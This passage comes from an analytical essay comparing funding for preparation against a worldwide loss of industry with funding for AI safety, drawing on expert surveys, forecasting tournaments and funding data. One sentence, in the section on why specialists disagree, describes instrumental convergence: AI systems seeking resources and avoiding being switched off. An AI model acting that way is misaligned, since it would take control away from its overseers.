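Later estimates use different units, and some don't measure cost-effectiveness. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, NunoSempere (2026) compares several in dollars per basis point of existential risk reduced. The analysis appeared in July 2026 but dates from a few years earlier. For his own estimate, he guesses that the AI safety community as a whole has reduced existential risk by 0.01% to 2%. He divides this by the community's cost, assuming 300 to 10,000 people at $70,000 to $150,000 each a year for three to seven years. The median is about $27 million per basis point, or 37 basis points per billion dollars.

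That is nearly twenty times the midpoint in the 2021 study, but it is an average for money already spent, and additional money probably achieves less. A comment on Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (2022) makes the same point about researchers. SoGive, the charity adviser that commissioned NunoSempere's analysis, also suspected that his cost per person might be too low, although it thought the community might have reduced the risk by more than he assumed.

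The student estimated that an early-career researcher does as much good as donating $5.1 million a year to GiveWell, which funds cheap ways of saving lives in poor countries. The student used a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe and attributed it to the forecasting group Samotsvety. The group's actual figure in 2022 was 25%. The student later acknowledged the error and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* measures value in years of life saved, with a low estimate of about 40 years for each year of research and a middle estimate of about a million.

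Comparing these two with the rest requires a cost per researcher. The conversions below use $110,000 a year, the middle of NunoSempere's range.

| Estimate | Basis points per billion dollars | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Denkenberger and colleagues | 2 (range 0.08–50) | The next dollar after $3 billion |
| NunoSempere | 37 (range 0.8–560) | The average dollar spent so far |
| *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, at 0.75% risk | 0.2 | One more early-career researcher |
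| The same, at 25% risk | 8 | One more early-career researcher |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* | 0.05 (low) and 180 (middle) | The average researcher |

The estimate in the last row depends heavily on guesses. In the low case, the field has a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1%, and in the middle case it has a 50% chance of cutting it by 5%. The two cases also use different assumptions about the number of researchers and the years they have, and their results differ by a factor of 4,000.

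NunoSempere also reports an illustrative project from Rethink Priorities that removes 0.6% of existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion. He mistakenly converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. Since 0.6% is 60 basis points, the correct figure is $133 million to $333 million per basis point, or 3 to 7.5 basis points per billion dollars. Another forum user, Linch, estimated $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, or 1 to 10 basis points per billion dollars, based on a gut feeling about the available grants.

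Estimates of what safety would be worth are much larger. Open Philanthropy once used a figure of $20 billion per basis point, but NunoSempere reads it as the most a funder could pay and still do better than by giving to global health. *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* uses an economic model in which spending at least 1% of GDP a year on the danger is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. Arguments like this value a life at what people in rich countries would pay to protect it. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) objects that this can mean $10 million a life, when charities save one for about $5,000. NunoSempere uses headphones to illustrate the confusion between what something is worth and what it costs. He would pay $6,000 for a good pair if he had to, but he can get one for less than $500, so he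 needs the lower price to work out how much benefit his budget will buy.

None of the later estimates is reliable enough to replace the figure of 2 basis points per billion dollars, but most of the central ones are higher. The growth of the field and the chance of doing harm are reasons to lower the figure, while a higher risk of catastrophe and cheap automated research are reasons to raise it. For the next dollar spent, a central estimate anywhere from 1 to 20 basis points per billion dollars seems defensible. At 20, the published advantage of preparation over AI safety would be a tenth as large.

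## What polls and expert surveys say about the risks

Nobody can measure how likely AI is to end civilisation, or how much of the long-term future a worldwide blackout would destroy, so the comparison relies on people's opinions about both. How far to trust those opinions depends on who and how many people answered, and exactly what they were asked.

### The conference poll

The poll model's average loss of 16% comes from the audience at the 2018 EA Global presentation. About half chose the highest range, 10–100%, and Denkenberger and colleagues recorded each of these answers as 30%. Half of 30% is 15%, so these answers account for about 15 of the 16 percentage points. Nearly everyone else must have chosen 1–10%, recorded as 3%, which adds about one more point.

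The mean therefore depends on counting every answer in the top range, 10% to 100%, as 30%. It would have been about 6% if everyone in that range had meant 10%, and about 51% if they had all meant 100%. A value near the geometric mean is sensible for such a wide range, but nothing in the poll confirms that 30% is right.

The study's main text does not give the number of respondents. Denkenberger and colleagues write that with exact answers, "likely one of them" would have gone above 40%, which suggests that there were few. In a group of ten, one person moving from the top range to the next one down would lower the mean by almost three points.

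It is also unclear how people understood the question. A reader of the 2019 draft by Denkenberger and colleagues asked how a percentage loss of "far future potential" relates to existential risk, and members of the audience may have wondered the same thing. Someone who thinks a full recovery is most likely but sees a 20% chance of permanent ruin should answer 20%, the average loss. If they reported the most likely outcome instead, they would answer close to zero.

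In the comments on the draft, Tieman called the poll a survey of existential risk researchers. The paper describes the respondents as a conference audience that included many people with knowledge of existential risk. The paper's description is safer, because these people had chosen to attend a talk on the subject. When a reader asked whether the draft's list of obstacles to recovery was the basis for the figure, Tieman replied that the figure came from the survey. The respondents' reasons for their answers are unknown.

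### Eight answers about food

The poll model's mean of 13% for the loss of a tenth of industry comes from a survey that ALLFED ran for *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. ALLFED sent the survey to 32 researchers on global catastrophes, and eight replied. Two of the eight had co-written the paper, and four were affiliates of ALLFED. These groups may overlap, so between two and four respondents had no connection with the paper or ALLFED.

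Respondents to the survey estimated how much humanity's potential would fall if a catastrophe suddenly cut world farm output by 10%. The examples given were a regional nuclear war, such as one between India and Pakistan, and an eruption as large as the one that chilled the summer of 1816. These examples suggest very different answers, because a regional nuclear war could start a larger one, whereas the cold summer of 1816 brought hunger to Europe and North America but did no obvious harm to humanity's long-term prospects. An answer based mainly on nuclear war has little to do with a solar storm.

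The eight answers ranged from 0.03% to 40%. The highest contributes 5 of the 13 percentage points in the mean. Respondents also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10, but the model doesn't use these ratings, so answers given with low confidence count as much as those given with high confidence.

ALLFED asked the same people how much its own work had already reduced the long-term harm. Their average estimate was 4% for a full-scale nuclear war and 6% for the smaller food shortfall, at a time when ALLFED had spent less than $1 million in total. Sandberg put both at 0.4%. Some of this gap may come from affiliates who thought well of their own organisation, but the averages don't show who gave the high scores.

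Denkenberger and colleagues list many of these problems themselves. They note that respondents could guess what the survey was for, that the questions assumed nuclear war would do lasting harm and preparation would help, and that ALLFED's affiliates might overrate both. They still think the survey is better than using their own opinions alone, because different people's biases partly balance out. But this does not help much when most of the respondents work for, or write with, the same organisation, because they are likely to err in the same direction.

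### Bates's criticisms and the survey of one

In his evaluation of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, Bates objected that the paper treated the survey's flaws as part of the unavoidable uncertainty about the far future, when the authors could have avoided many of them. He suggested surveying more people, printing all eight answers in a table, and checking whether the result changed without the answers from the authors and ALLFED's affiliates. He also noted that the paper presents the lowest of the eight answers as the 5th percentile, which makes the range look more precise than eight answers allow. Some other inputs came from earlier papers by Denkenberger and Pearce, so the "survey" version was partly the authors' own opinion.

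Bates described the version Sandberg filled in as effectively another survey with one respondent. Sandberg is an expert on existential risk, but the model also needs estimates about agricultural research, and Bates saw no reason why one person should supply them all. He also suspected that Sandberg had known the survey results before choosing his own numbers. He was therefore "extremely hesitant" to treat agreement between the two versions as evidence that the conclusion was robust.

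The authors replied that they had not shown Sandberg the other version's inputs, which answers the suspicion of copying, at least for the food paper. But they conceded that the field is small and that a few influential early works may have anchored everyone's estimates, meaning that people start from a number they have seen and adjust it too little. Their example was the Future of Humanity Institute's 2008 survey of global catastrophic risks, which reported a median 19% chance of human extinction by 2100. Sandberg co-wrote that survey, so he knew the field's usual numbers well.

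Sandberg also gave some of the same estimates in both papers. He put the loss at 5–10% for both full-scale nuclear war and a worldwide loss of industry, and at 0.001–0.1% for both a 10% food shortfall and the loss of a tenth of industry. Nuclear war would also burn cities and darken the skies for years, so the identical ranges look more like a general view of large and small catastrophes than a separate study of each, although he may have concluded that the disasters are about equally harmful. The industry paper therefore adds little independent evidence on this point to the food paper.

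There are better ways to survey experts. Anca Hanea, another of the evaluators, works on structured expert judgement, in which researchers may test experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. For future work, Denkenberger and colleagues recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2024) used a Delphi survey in a study of 40 risks and assessed three as potentially existential: environmental degradation, environmental disasters and loss of human control.

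### Larger estimates for AI, nuclear war and all causes

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. His figures are one person's judgement, but many people in the field use them.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Over several months, the participants made forecasts, worked in teams and tried to persuade one another.

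The largest survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024). The 2,778 people who responded in late 2023 had published at leading AI conferences and made up about 15% of those invited.

| Source | Outcome and period | AI | Nuclear war | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 0.1% | 17% |
| Tournament, superforecasters (median) | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.07% | 1% |
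| Tournament, specialists (median) | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 6% |
| Grace and colleagues (median) | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% | Not asked | Not asked |

The model of AI risk that Denkenberger and colleagues use gives a risk of about 5%, which is well within this range. They note that their 16% total for all causes agrees with Ord's, but they attribute only 26% of it to AI, against about 60% in his figures. If they had used his share, their estimate of the risk from AI would have been about 9%. They took the upper end of their range for the total from the astronomer Martin Rees's figure of 50%, but Rees was writing about whether our present civilisation would survive the century. Civilisation could collapse and later recover without an existential catastrophe, so 50% is too high as an estimate of existential risk.

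The disagreement is far wider for nuclear war. The eight respondents to ALLFED's survey thought that a full-scale war would remove 42% of long-term value on average, and the chance of such a war in the food model is about 0.6% a year. Together these imply an expected loss of about 11% over fifty years, whereas Ord's figure for a whole century is 0.1%. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because Ord leaves out futures that are only somewhat worse and counts separately the ways a war could make other catastrophes more likely. These differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

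Tournament participants also estimated the chance that a nuclear catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median was 4% for superforecasters and 8% for specialists. As another rough check, we can divide the extinction figures by these medians, which suggests that about 2% and 7% of such catastrophes, respectively, would end in extinction. If so, almost all of the 42% would have to come from failed recovery, worse values or later disasters.

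### The question that nobody asked

None of these larger exercises has a separate question about a loss of industry, or about whether humanity would recover from a collapse. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers, but he does not give its probability. The tournament's single estimate for natural causes, which covers asteroids and volcanoes, would presumably also cover a catastrophic solar storm.

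Suppose that ten million people survive a collapse and their descendants farm by hand until the species dies out. Ord would count this as an existential catastrophe. It would not count as extinction in the tournament, where extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive, or in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, which asked 251 Americans how likely humanity was to go extinct within a century, "such that no human being will ever live anymore". Low extinction figures are therefore only weak evidence against the 16% or the 7%, because they leave out one of the main outcomes that industrial-loss preparation is supposed to prevent.

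The tournament is more useful for testing estimates of how often a worldwide loss of industry might happen. Such a loss would probably kill more than a tenth of humanity, so its probability should be no higher than the total for catastrophes of that size from all causes. Superforecasters' median estimate of that total by 2100 was 9%, and specialists' was 20%. At the poll model's mean of 0.3% a year, a worldwide loss of industry has a 21% chance of happening over the same 78 years, which is higher than both medians. At Sandberg's 0.09% a year, the chance is about 7%, which is below both medians but would account for most of the superforecasters' total.

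This counts against the poll model's mean, but not decisively. Some losses of industry would result from nuclear wars and pandemics, which the participants had already considered. They may also have overlooked solar storms and grid attacks because nobody asked about them. ALLFED's case for preparation is that people neglect this danger, and people who neglect it would give a low estimate whether or not the risk was low.

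### How the wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues asked about AI catastrophe in several ways. The median estimate was 5% when they asked whether advances in AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. It rose to 10% when they specified that humans would be unable to control the AI, even though this narrower event can't be more likely. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the change in wording doubled the median.

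The researchers also gave very different dates for two nearly identical milestones. Their median estimate was that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would be possible by 2047, but they did not expect AI to be able to fully automate every occupation until 2116.

The form of the answer can matter even more. When the Forecasting Research Institute also asked members of the public about the risk of extinction by 2100, those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". They gave a median of about 1 in 15 million. People who have no firm belief about a risk seem to base their answers on the scale they are given. The conference poll's scale had a single option for everything below one in a thousand. The mean might have been far below 16% if the audience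 had been given odds instead of percentages.

### Why specialists worry more than forecasters

In the tournament, AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI eight times as high as the superforecasters did, and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. One explanation is that the specialists know things that others don't. Another is that people who expect a technology to kill everyone are more likely to spend their careers trying to prevent it. The same applies to researchers who study food and blackouts. Superforecasters have less of this selection bias, but they earned their reputations on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and no one has a record of predicting extinctions.

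Specialists also disagree with one another. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad camps, one seeing AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they may not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to know least about such arguments. A low estimate from a typical AI researcher is therefore weaker evidence, because that researcher may never have considered the case for a high one. But this pattern doesn't show that the arguments are correct, since people who find an argument unconvincing have little reason to learn its vocabulary.

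A donor who uses the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% instead of the specialists' 3% would value AI safety about one-eighth as much.

### Forecasters' record on AI progress

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's shorter-term questions that had been resolved and found that both groups had underestimated the pace of AI progress, superforecasters more than specialists. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had on average given the actual results a probability of about 10%, and the specialists about 25%. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

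The AI researchers also underestimated how fast AI would progress. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their median estimate of when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer.

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median answer of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters, assuming such AI arrives this century. Superforecasters used to expect slower progress than specialists, but on this question they no longer did. Both dates may prove too late, as earlier forecasts did.

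These errors are a weaker reason than they seem to distrust the superforecasters' low figure for AI risk. Someone who doesn't expect powerful AI for decades will see less danger from it before 2100, but the institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and how much existential risk they expected. A person can correctly predict how fast AI will improve and still misjudge whether it will be dangerous. Forecasts about blackouts have no similar record, because the events in question have not happened.

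### What money would achieve

A donor comparing the two causes needs to know how much of each risk the next million dollars would remove, as well as how large each risk is. If AI had a 10% chance of ending civilisation but nobody knew how to reduce it, a donation to AI safety would achieve nothing. The money might do more good against a much smaller risk if a few thousand radios could halve it.

The large surveys contain little evidence about how much an extra donation would reduce the risks. Grace and colleagues asked whether society should give AI safety research more priority, and about 70% of respondents said yes, but a donor can't work out from this how much risk each dollar would remove. Ord and the tournament's participants estimated the size of the risks, but not the effect of an extra donation.

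The small surveys, despite their faults, included questions about how much preparation would help. The conference audience estimated the loss with and without $30 million of preparation. ALLFED's eight respondents estimated how much of the long-term harm $100 million of work on resilient foods would prevent, and their average was 30% for both nuclear war and the smaller shortfall. But individual answers for nuclear war ranged from 3% to 90%, a thirtyfold disagreement about how much good the work would do.

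Nobody has put the same question about AI safety to a comparable group. The Oxford model's estimate that doubling all safety work would avert 3% of AI catastrophes is not based on a survey. In a fairer test, one panel with few ties to either cause would estimate the long-term harm from both dangers, with and without the same extra sum. This would cost very little compared with the $30 million at stake, and the panel's biases would at least apply to both causes.

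## How past spending changes the value of the next dollar

The estimates that preparation prevents 40% or 3% of the harm are for the whole programme, but a donor today would pay only for the next part of it. Denkenberger and colleagues value that part by assuming logarithmic returns, under which the next dollar's value is inversely proportional to the total already spent. Hardly anyone had spent money on preparation by 2021, so this assumption makes the next dollar worth far more than the average one.

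### From the average dollar to the next one

Suppose that spending a total of S dollars on a cause achieves a benefit of

**k × ln(S/S₀)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm, S₀ is the spending at which benefits begin, and k is a constant that is larger for more promising causes. Each doubling of total spending adds the same benefit, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 achieves as much as going from $10 million to $20 million. The value of the next dollar is the slope of this curve, k/S.

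Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that less than $100,000 has been spent directly on preparing for the loss of industry, mostly in volunteers' time. Raising the total from $100,000 to $50 million would add k × ln(500), or about 6.2k, so the average dollar would achieve about k/8,000,000. The next dollar would achieve k/100,000, or 80 times the average, and the last would achieve k/50,000,000, or about a sixth of the average. In the study, the next dollar achieves about 70 times the average for the $50 million programme in the Sandberg model, and about 50 times the average for the $30 million programme in the poll model.

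Using mean values, preparation does more good than AI safety in the Sandberg model only when past spending is taken into account. The average dollar spent on preparation does 0.2 times as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety, but the next dollar does 20 times as much. In the poll model, the average dollar spent on preparation already does 100 times as much good, and logarithmic returns raise this to 5,000 times for the next dollar.

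Under the same formula, even the strongest claim justifies only limited spending. If preparation is 20 times as good as AI safety when total spending on preparation is $100,000, the two are equal when that total reaches $2 million. A donor who accepted the Sandberg model and maximised expected value would therefore pay for about 4% of the $50 million programme and give the rest to AI safety.

### Why returns might be logarithmic

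The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* derives a logarithmic curve from uncertainty about how much spending a problem needs. Suppose researchers will solve a problem once total spending reaches some threshold, and will achieve nothing before then. If nobody knows the threshold even to the nearest factor of ten, it might be as likely to lie between $100,000 and $1 million as between $1 million and $10 million. If x and y are the lowest and highest plausible thresholds, the chance of success by the time spending reaches z is ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x). Every doubling of spending then adds the same chance of success, and the chance that one more dollar solves the problem is proportional to 1/z.

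Owen Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to whole fields of many different problems, where people tend to solve the cheap and valuable ones first. He notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while research spending has grown exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. But he calls logarithmic returns a law only in the loose sense that Moore's law is one. He also warns that the theory fails at the very start and end of a field, and a field that has spent only $100,000 is very near its start.

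Cotton-Barratt also cites a paper by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. The number of first-rate contributors rose with the logarithm of the total in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* reports that Open Philanthropy treats returns to grants as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 modelled GiveWell's returns as diminishing more slowly than a square root implies. In that model, the next dollar's value falls only as the 0.375th power of spending.

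The choice of curve greatly affects the value of the first dollars. The table applies each curve to the $50 million programme, starting from $100,000, and leaves the value of AI safety unchanged.

| Value of the next dollar | Compared with the programme's average dollar | Compared with AI safety, Sandberg model |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/S (logarithmic) | 80 times | 20 times, as published |
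| Proportional to 1/√S (square root) | 12 times | 2–3 times |
| Proportional to 1/S^0.375 | 7 times | 1–2 times |
| Constant | The same | 0.2 times |

Wagner-Döbler's count is an uncertain measure of progress, and feeding people after a blackout is not much like publishing papers. But the only evidence here about young fields supports the square root, which would remove most of the 20-fold advantage.

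### Could an unfinished programme be worthless?

In his evaluation of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, Bates objected to valuing individual dollars. He took the paper's $86 million to be the price of an invention, which either exists or doesn't. Spending would then achieve nothing until it reached the full amount. He was surprised that the paper tested only a logarithmic curve.

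Denkenberger and colleagues replied that the money covers separate pieces of research, planning and piloting. Early research costs little and raises the chance that the rest will succeed. For example, they said recent work on which foods would be cheapest and feed the most people could make later spending much more effective.

The two positions are closer than they look, since the Global Priorities Project's model also has a threshold below which money achieves nothing. Its curve is smooth because nobody knows where the threshold is. If everyone knew that a plan would work at exactly $86 million and not before, Bates would be right. The Global Priorities Project also mentions a mixed case, in which a task of unknown difficulty has a predictable, unavoidable cost as well. Returns then become logarithmic only after spending has covered that cost.

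Preparing for the loss of industry is a mixture of this kind. Writing and testing instructions fits the logarithmic model fairly well, because nobody knows how many attempts it will take to produce a leaflet that an office worker can follow, and a good leaflet on boiling water is useful even if the one on ploughing is still bad.

The radio network is at first closer to what Bates describes, because a receiver is useless until a transmitter works. After that, each new receiver serves another district, so returns would fall slowly as the network spread from crowded areas to emptier ones.

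Government plans need a minimum amount of funding in each country to be useful, since a half-negotiated agreement to take in refugees doesn't help anyone. But these thresholds may be low. In a 2023 funding appeal, ALLFED priced a basic preparedness plan for a new region at $10,000, and one with more tailoring and contact with officials at about $100,000. With many small thresholds, the total benefit would rise fairly smoothly as spending increased.

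The parts of the programme also depend on one another, because good instructions can't help people who never receive them. Denkenberger and colleagues accept that the first measures would work less well without the full programme, but think a few informed people could still save their own communities. That seems plausible for the first few hundred thousand dollars, which would mostly buy instructions and tests.

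If preparation worked only when complete, the right figure would be the average value per dollar, multiplied by the chance that the rest gets funded. In the Sandberg model, a one-in-ten chance of completion would make a dollar spent on preparation worth about 0.02 times as much as a dollar spent on AI safety.

### Money spent on preparation

The starting figure of $100,000 leaves out spending for other purposes that also helps with preparation. Denkenberger and colleagues mention work on less industrial farming and the blueprints from Open Source Ecology, which together might replace tens of millions of dollars of preparation. They count this work towards the later part of the programme but not the beginning, because very cheap steps have not yet been taken. This is reasonable, but the result is sensitive to it. If $10 million of the related work counted from the start, the next dollar would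 be worth 2.5 times the average for a $50 million programme, rather than 80 times.

ALLFED has also kept working since 2021. In its 2023 appeal, it called industrial loss its "more neglected" line of research and asked for $300,000 to employ about three people, who would study wood gas and backup communications, including a satellite that could contact mobile phones directly. It asked for another $500,000 to employ about five people, mainly to research catastrophes that destroy both harvests and industry. By late 2025, it was asking for $80,000 for one person to study such combined catastrophes. It also needed about $400,000 beyond what it expected from major funders to keep its core team and main projects going for a year.

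These are the amounts requested, and neither appeal gives ALLFED's income or the share spent on industrial loss. At the 2023 price of $100,000 per person per year, two people working on industrial loss for five years would have cost $1 million. If total spending is now about $1 million, logarithmic returns make the next dollar worth a tenth of the 2021 estimate. Preparation would then be twice as good a use of money as AI safety in the Sandberg model, and 500 times as good in the poll model.

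### Money spent on AI safety

The 2021 study valued AI safety at the point where the field had spent $3 billion. The field spent only about $9 million in 2017, so that point was far off, but the field has since grown quickly. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what the main philanthropic funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million |
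|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

The totals are probably somewhat too high. Some money is counted twice because one funder gave it to another, and Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November 2026. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) uses a much lower figure for 2025, $220 million, as the baseline for a model of future giving. That seems too low unless AI safety is defined very strictly, because Coefficient Giving alone reports committing $351 million to technical safety, security and building up the field that year.

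The bulletin's figures for the two years total about $2.4 billion. With earlier grants, philanthropists will probably have given roughly $3 billion by the end of 2026, so the study's assumption now fits philanthropic spending fairly well.

Companies and governments also spend money on AI safety, but there is no good total. Manifund's bulletin lists computing time worth $250 million that the chip maker NVIDIA has committed over five years, $5 million from the data company Mercor, and a fund of over £27 million at the UK AI Security Institute, to which companies and philanthropists also contribute. The bulletin doesn't count companies' own safety teams, which may cost more than all of these combined. If companies and governments have spent as much as philanthropists, the total is about $6 billion and the next dollar for AI safety is worth half the study's estimate.

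After both updates, the next dollar is 2 to 4 times as valuable spent on preparation as on AI safety in the Sandberg model, and 500 to 1,000 times as valuable in the poll model. These ranges are based on a fixed k for each cause. k has probably changed for AI safety, since experiments on today's models may be worth more than the opportunities the field has already used up.

AI safety may also be about to receive much more. In PierreChuzeville's central scenario, annual giving rises from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, as shares in AI companies become easier to sell. The field could use only $920 million of that well in 2028, and its capacity would not catch up with giving until 2033. The scenario relies on guesses about share prices and donors' intentions, and its figure for 2027 is below what the bulletin reports for 2025. But if something similar happened, the next dollar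 for AI safety would lose value faster than k/S implies, because much of the money would sit unused.

### How funders have judged the cause

In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants for work on humanity's long-term prospects, considered Jeffrey Ladish's application for five months' support to study whether a project could preserve the knowledge and skills needed to rebuild after a collapse. One of the fund's managers declined to recommend the grant. The manager had not yet heard of a collapse that seemed likely and that people could take concrete precautions against, and thought the field had too little money to cover every possibility. Conversations with Ladish and a former ALLFED employee made the manager more enthusiastic about research into the question, but not about founding an organisation.

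The manager also listed questions whose answers could justify much more funding. One was whether modern civilisation is fragile in ways that don't depend on how many people die, and whether anyone could prepare for them. A loss of industry is an obvious candidate for this kind of fragility, and the research on wood gas, farming and backup radio is an attempt to find out whether people could prepare for it.

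Ladish later spent a couple of months on the subject anyway. He concluded that collapse was plausible within a century, that recovery would probably take between a few decades and a couple of hundred years, and that governments could do far more about it than individuals. He then moved to other risks because he lacked the skills and resources for a project that large. His conclusion about governments supports ALLFED's work with them, but his expectation of recovery is a reason to lower the estimate of long-term harm.

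Since then, funders have moved further towards AI. ALLFED reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund has almost entirely stopped supporting work on global catastrophes other than those from AI and AI-created biological risks, and that Open Philanthropy gives very little to such work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added separate rounds in 2026 for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, but none for surviving a collapse.

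The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says that the fund had a broad remit but had come to deal mostly with AI risk. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, will support nuclear and biological work only where it involves AI, so an application about solar storms would have almost no chance there. EA Funds says it sees fewer opportunities outside AI and has little expertise in those areas.

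Independent reviewers have been less dismissive. ALLFED quotes NunoSempere, who strongly disagreed with its estimates of its own impact and of the chance of cost overruns, but found the case for having an organisation in this area "relatively solid".

The refusals are some evidence against the published ratios. ALLFED's $400,000 gap is about one five-thousandth of what philanthropists expect to give to AI safety in 2026. A large funder who believed preparation was even 20 times as good as AI safety could easily afford to close the gap. But funders may have refused without examining the estimates, since a fund whose staff all work on AI has nobody assigned to assess a radio network.

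### One budget, mostly different staff

The two causes compete for some of the same money. Dustin Moskovitz is one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving, and he and Jaan Tallinn paid for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026. When funders like these narrow their focus to AI, preparation loses money directly. The competition also works the other way on a small scale, as when a group of donors offered in late 2025 to match gifts to ALLFED up to $20,000 with money that would otherwise have gone to other causes.

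However, AI safety receives so much more money that preparation for collapse could grow a great deal without much effect on AI safety. The entire $30 million programme would cost about as much as philanthropists expect to give to AI safety every six days in 2026.

AI safety also needs some things more than money. According to EA Funds, the field is short of organisations that can use funding, and of founders to start them. Preparation mostly needs different specialists from AI safety, but both causes need people who can found an organisation, raise funds or persuade a government. Losing a good founder to preparation could hurt AI safety more than losing the money.

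## What the two published models find

Denkenberger and colleagues combined their estimates of probability, harm, effectiveness and cost in a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. Each of their 32,000 runs gives one figure for the long-term value protected by a dollar spent on preparation and another for a dollar spent on AI safety. They then compared the two averages and calculated the share of runs in which preparation did better.

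Most of the inputs are lognormal distributions. To sample them evenly, the models divide each distribution into equally likely slices and use the middle of each slice once, in shuffled order. For the conference poll, each run picks one of the audience's recorded answers at random. Versions of the models built in two different programs gave matching results, apart from random variation. This makes a programming error less likely, but not a bad input, because both versions used the same inputs.

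| Dollar spent on preparation | Poll model, times as good as AI safety | Poll model, runs won | Sandberg model, times as good as AI safety | Sandberg model, runs won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next dollar, after the first $100,000 | 5,000 | 99+% | 20 | 99% |
| Average dollar | 100 | 95% | 0.2 | 76% |
| Last dollar | 20 | 88% | 0.05 | 50% |

The comparison is always with the next dollar for AI safety after $3 billion.

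The two models give the same answer about the next dollar, although that result depends heavily on logarithmic returns. Their answers differ for the whole programme: in the poll model, even the last dollar is a much better use of money than AI safety, whereas in the Sandberg model it achieves a twentieth as much on average. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest using some of the early money to find out whether the rest is worth spending. This is sensible under either model, since a trial of the instructions would cost little and could show whether Sandberg's 3% or the poll's 40% is closer to the truth.

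A result of 99% means only that preparation was the better use of money in 99% of the simulated runs. If the inputs are wrong, the real chance that preparation is better could be far lower. Scott Janzwood, a political scientist who evaluated *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* for The Unjournal, warned that policymakers might think such a figure came from historical frequencies or experiments.

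### The Sandberg model by hand

The Sandberg model is simple enough to check without a computer. The median of a lognormal input is the square root of its 5th percentile times its 95th. For example, Sandberg's range for the protection period is 5 to 50 years, so the median is √(5 × 50), or about 16 years. Putting the medians into the formula for a worldwide loss of industry gives:

**0.087% a year × 16 years × 7% × 2.2% ÷ $27 million ≈ 8×10⁻¹³ per dollar**

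The first two numbers give a 1.4% chance that industry stops while the preparation is still useful. That would remove 7% of long-term value, so the expected loss is about 0.1%. Preparation costing $27 million would prevent 2.2% of this expected loss, or about a fifth of a basis point of long-term value. That is equivalent to 8 basis points per billion dollars. Counting the scenario in which a tenth of industry is lost would raise this estimate by only about a thirtieth.

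The study's own range for the average dollar is 1×10⁻¹³ to 8×10⁻¹², with a midpoint of 9×10⁻¹³, so the hand calculation comes close. The midpoint for AI safety is 2×10⁻¹³, or 2 basis points per billion dollars. At these midpoints, the average dollar spent on preparation does about four times as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety, even in the more sceptical model.

In the poll model, the range for the average dollar is 4×10⁻¹³ to 3×10⁻⁹. The midpoint is about 350 basis points per billion dollars, some 170 times the midpoint for AI safety, and the average is higher still. Denkenberger and colleagues report that having the preparation in place one year sooner would protect 0.07% of long-term value on average. About 0.02 percentage points come from a worldwide loss (0.3% × 16% × 40%) and 0.05 from the loss of a tenth (3% × 13% × 12%). Most of the average benefit therefore depends on the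 13%, which comes from eight answers about a food shortage.

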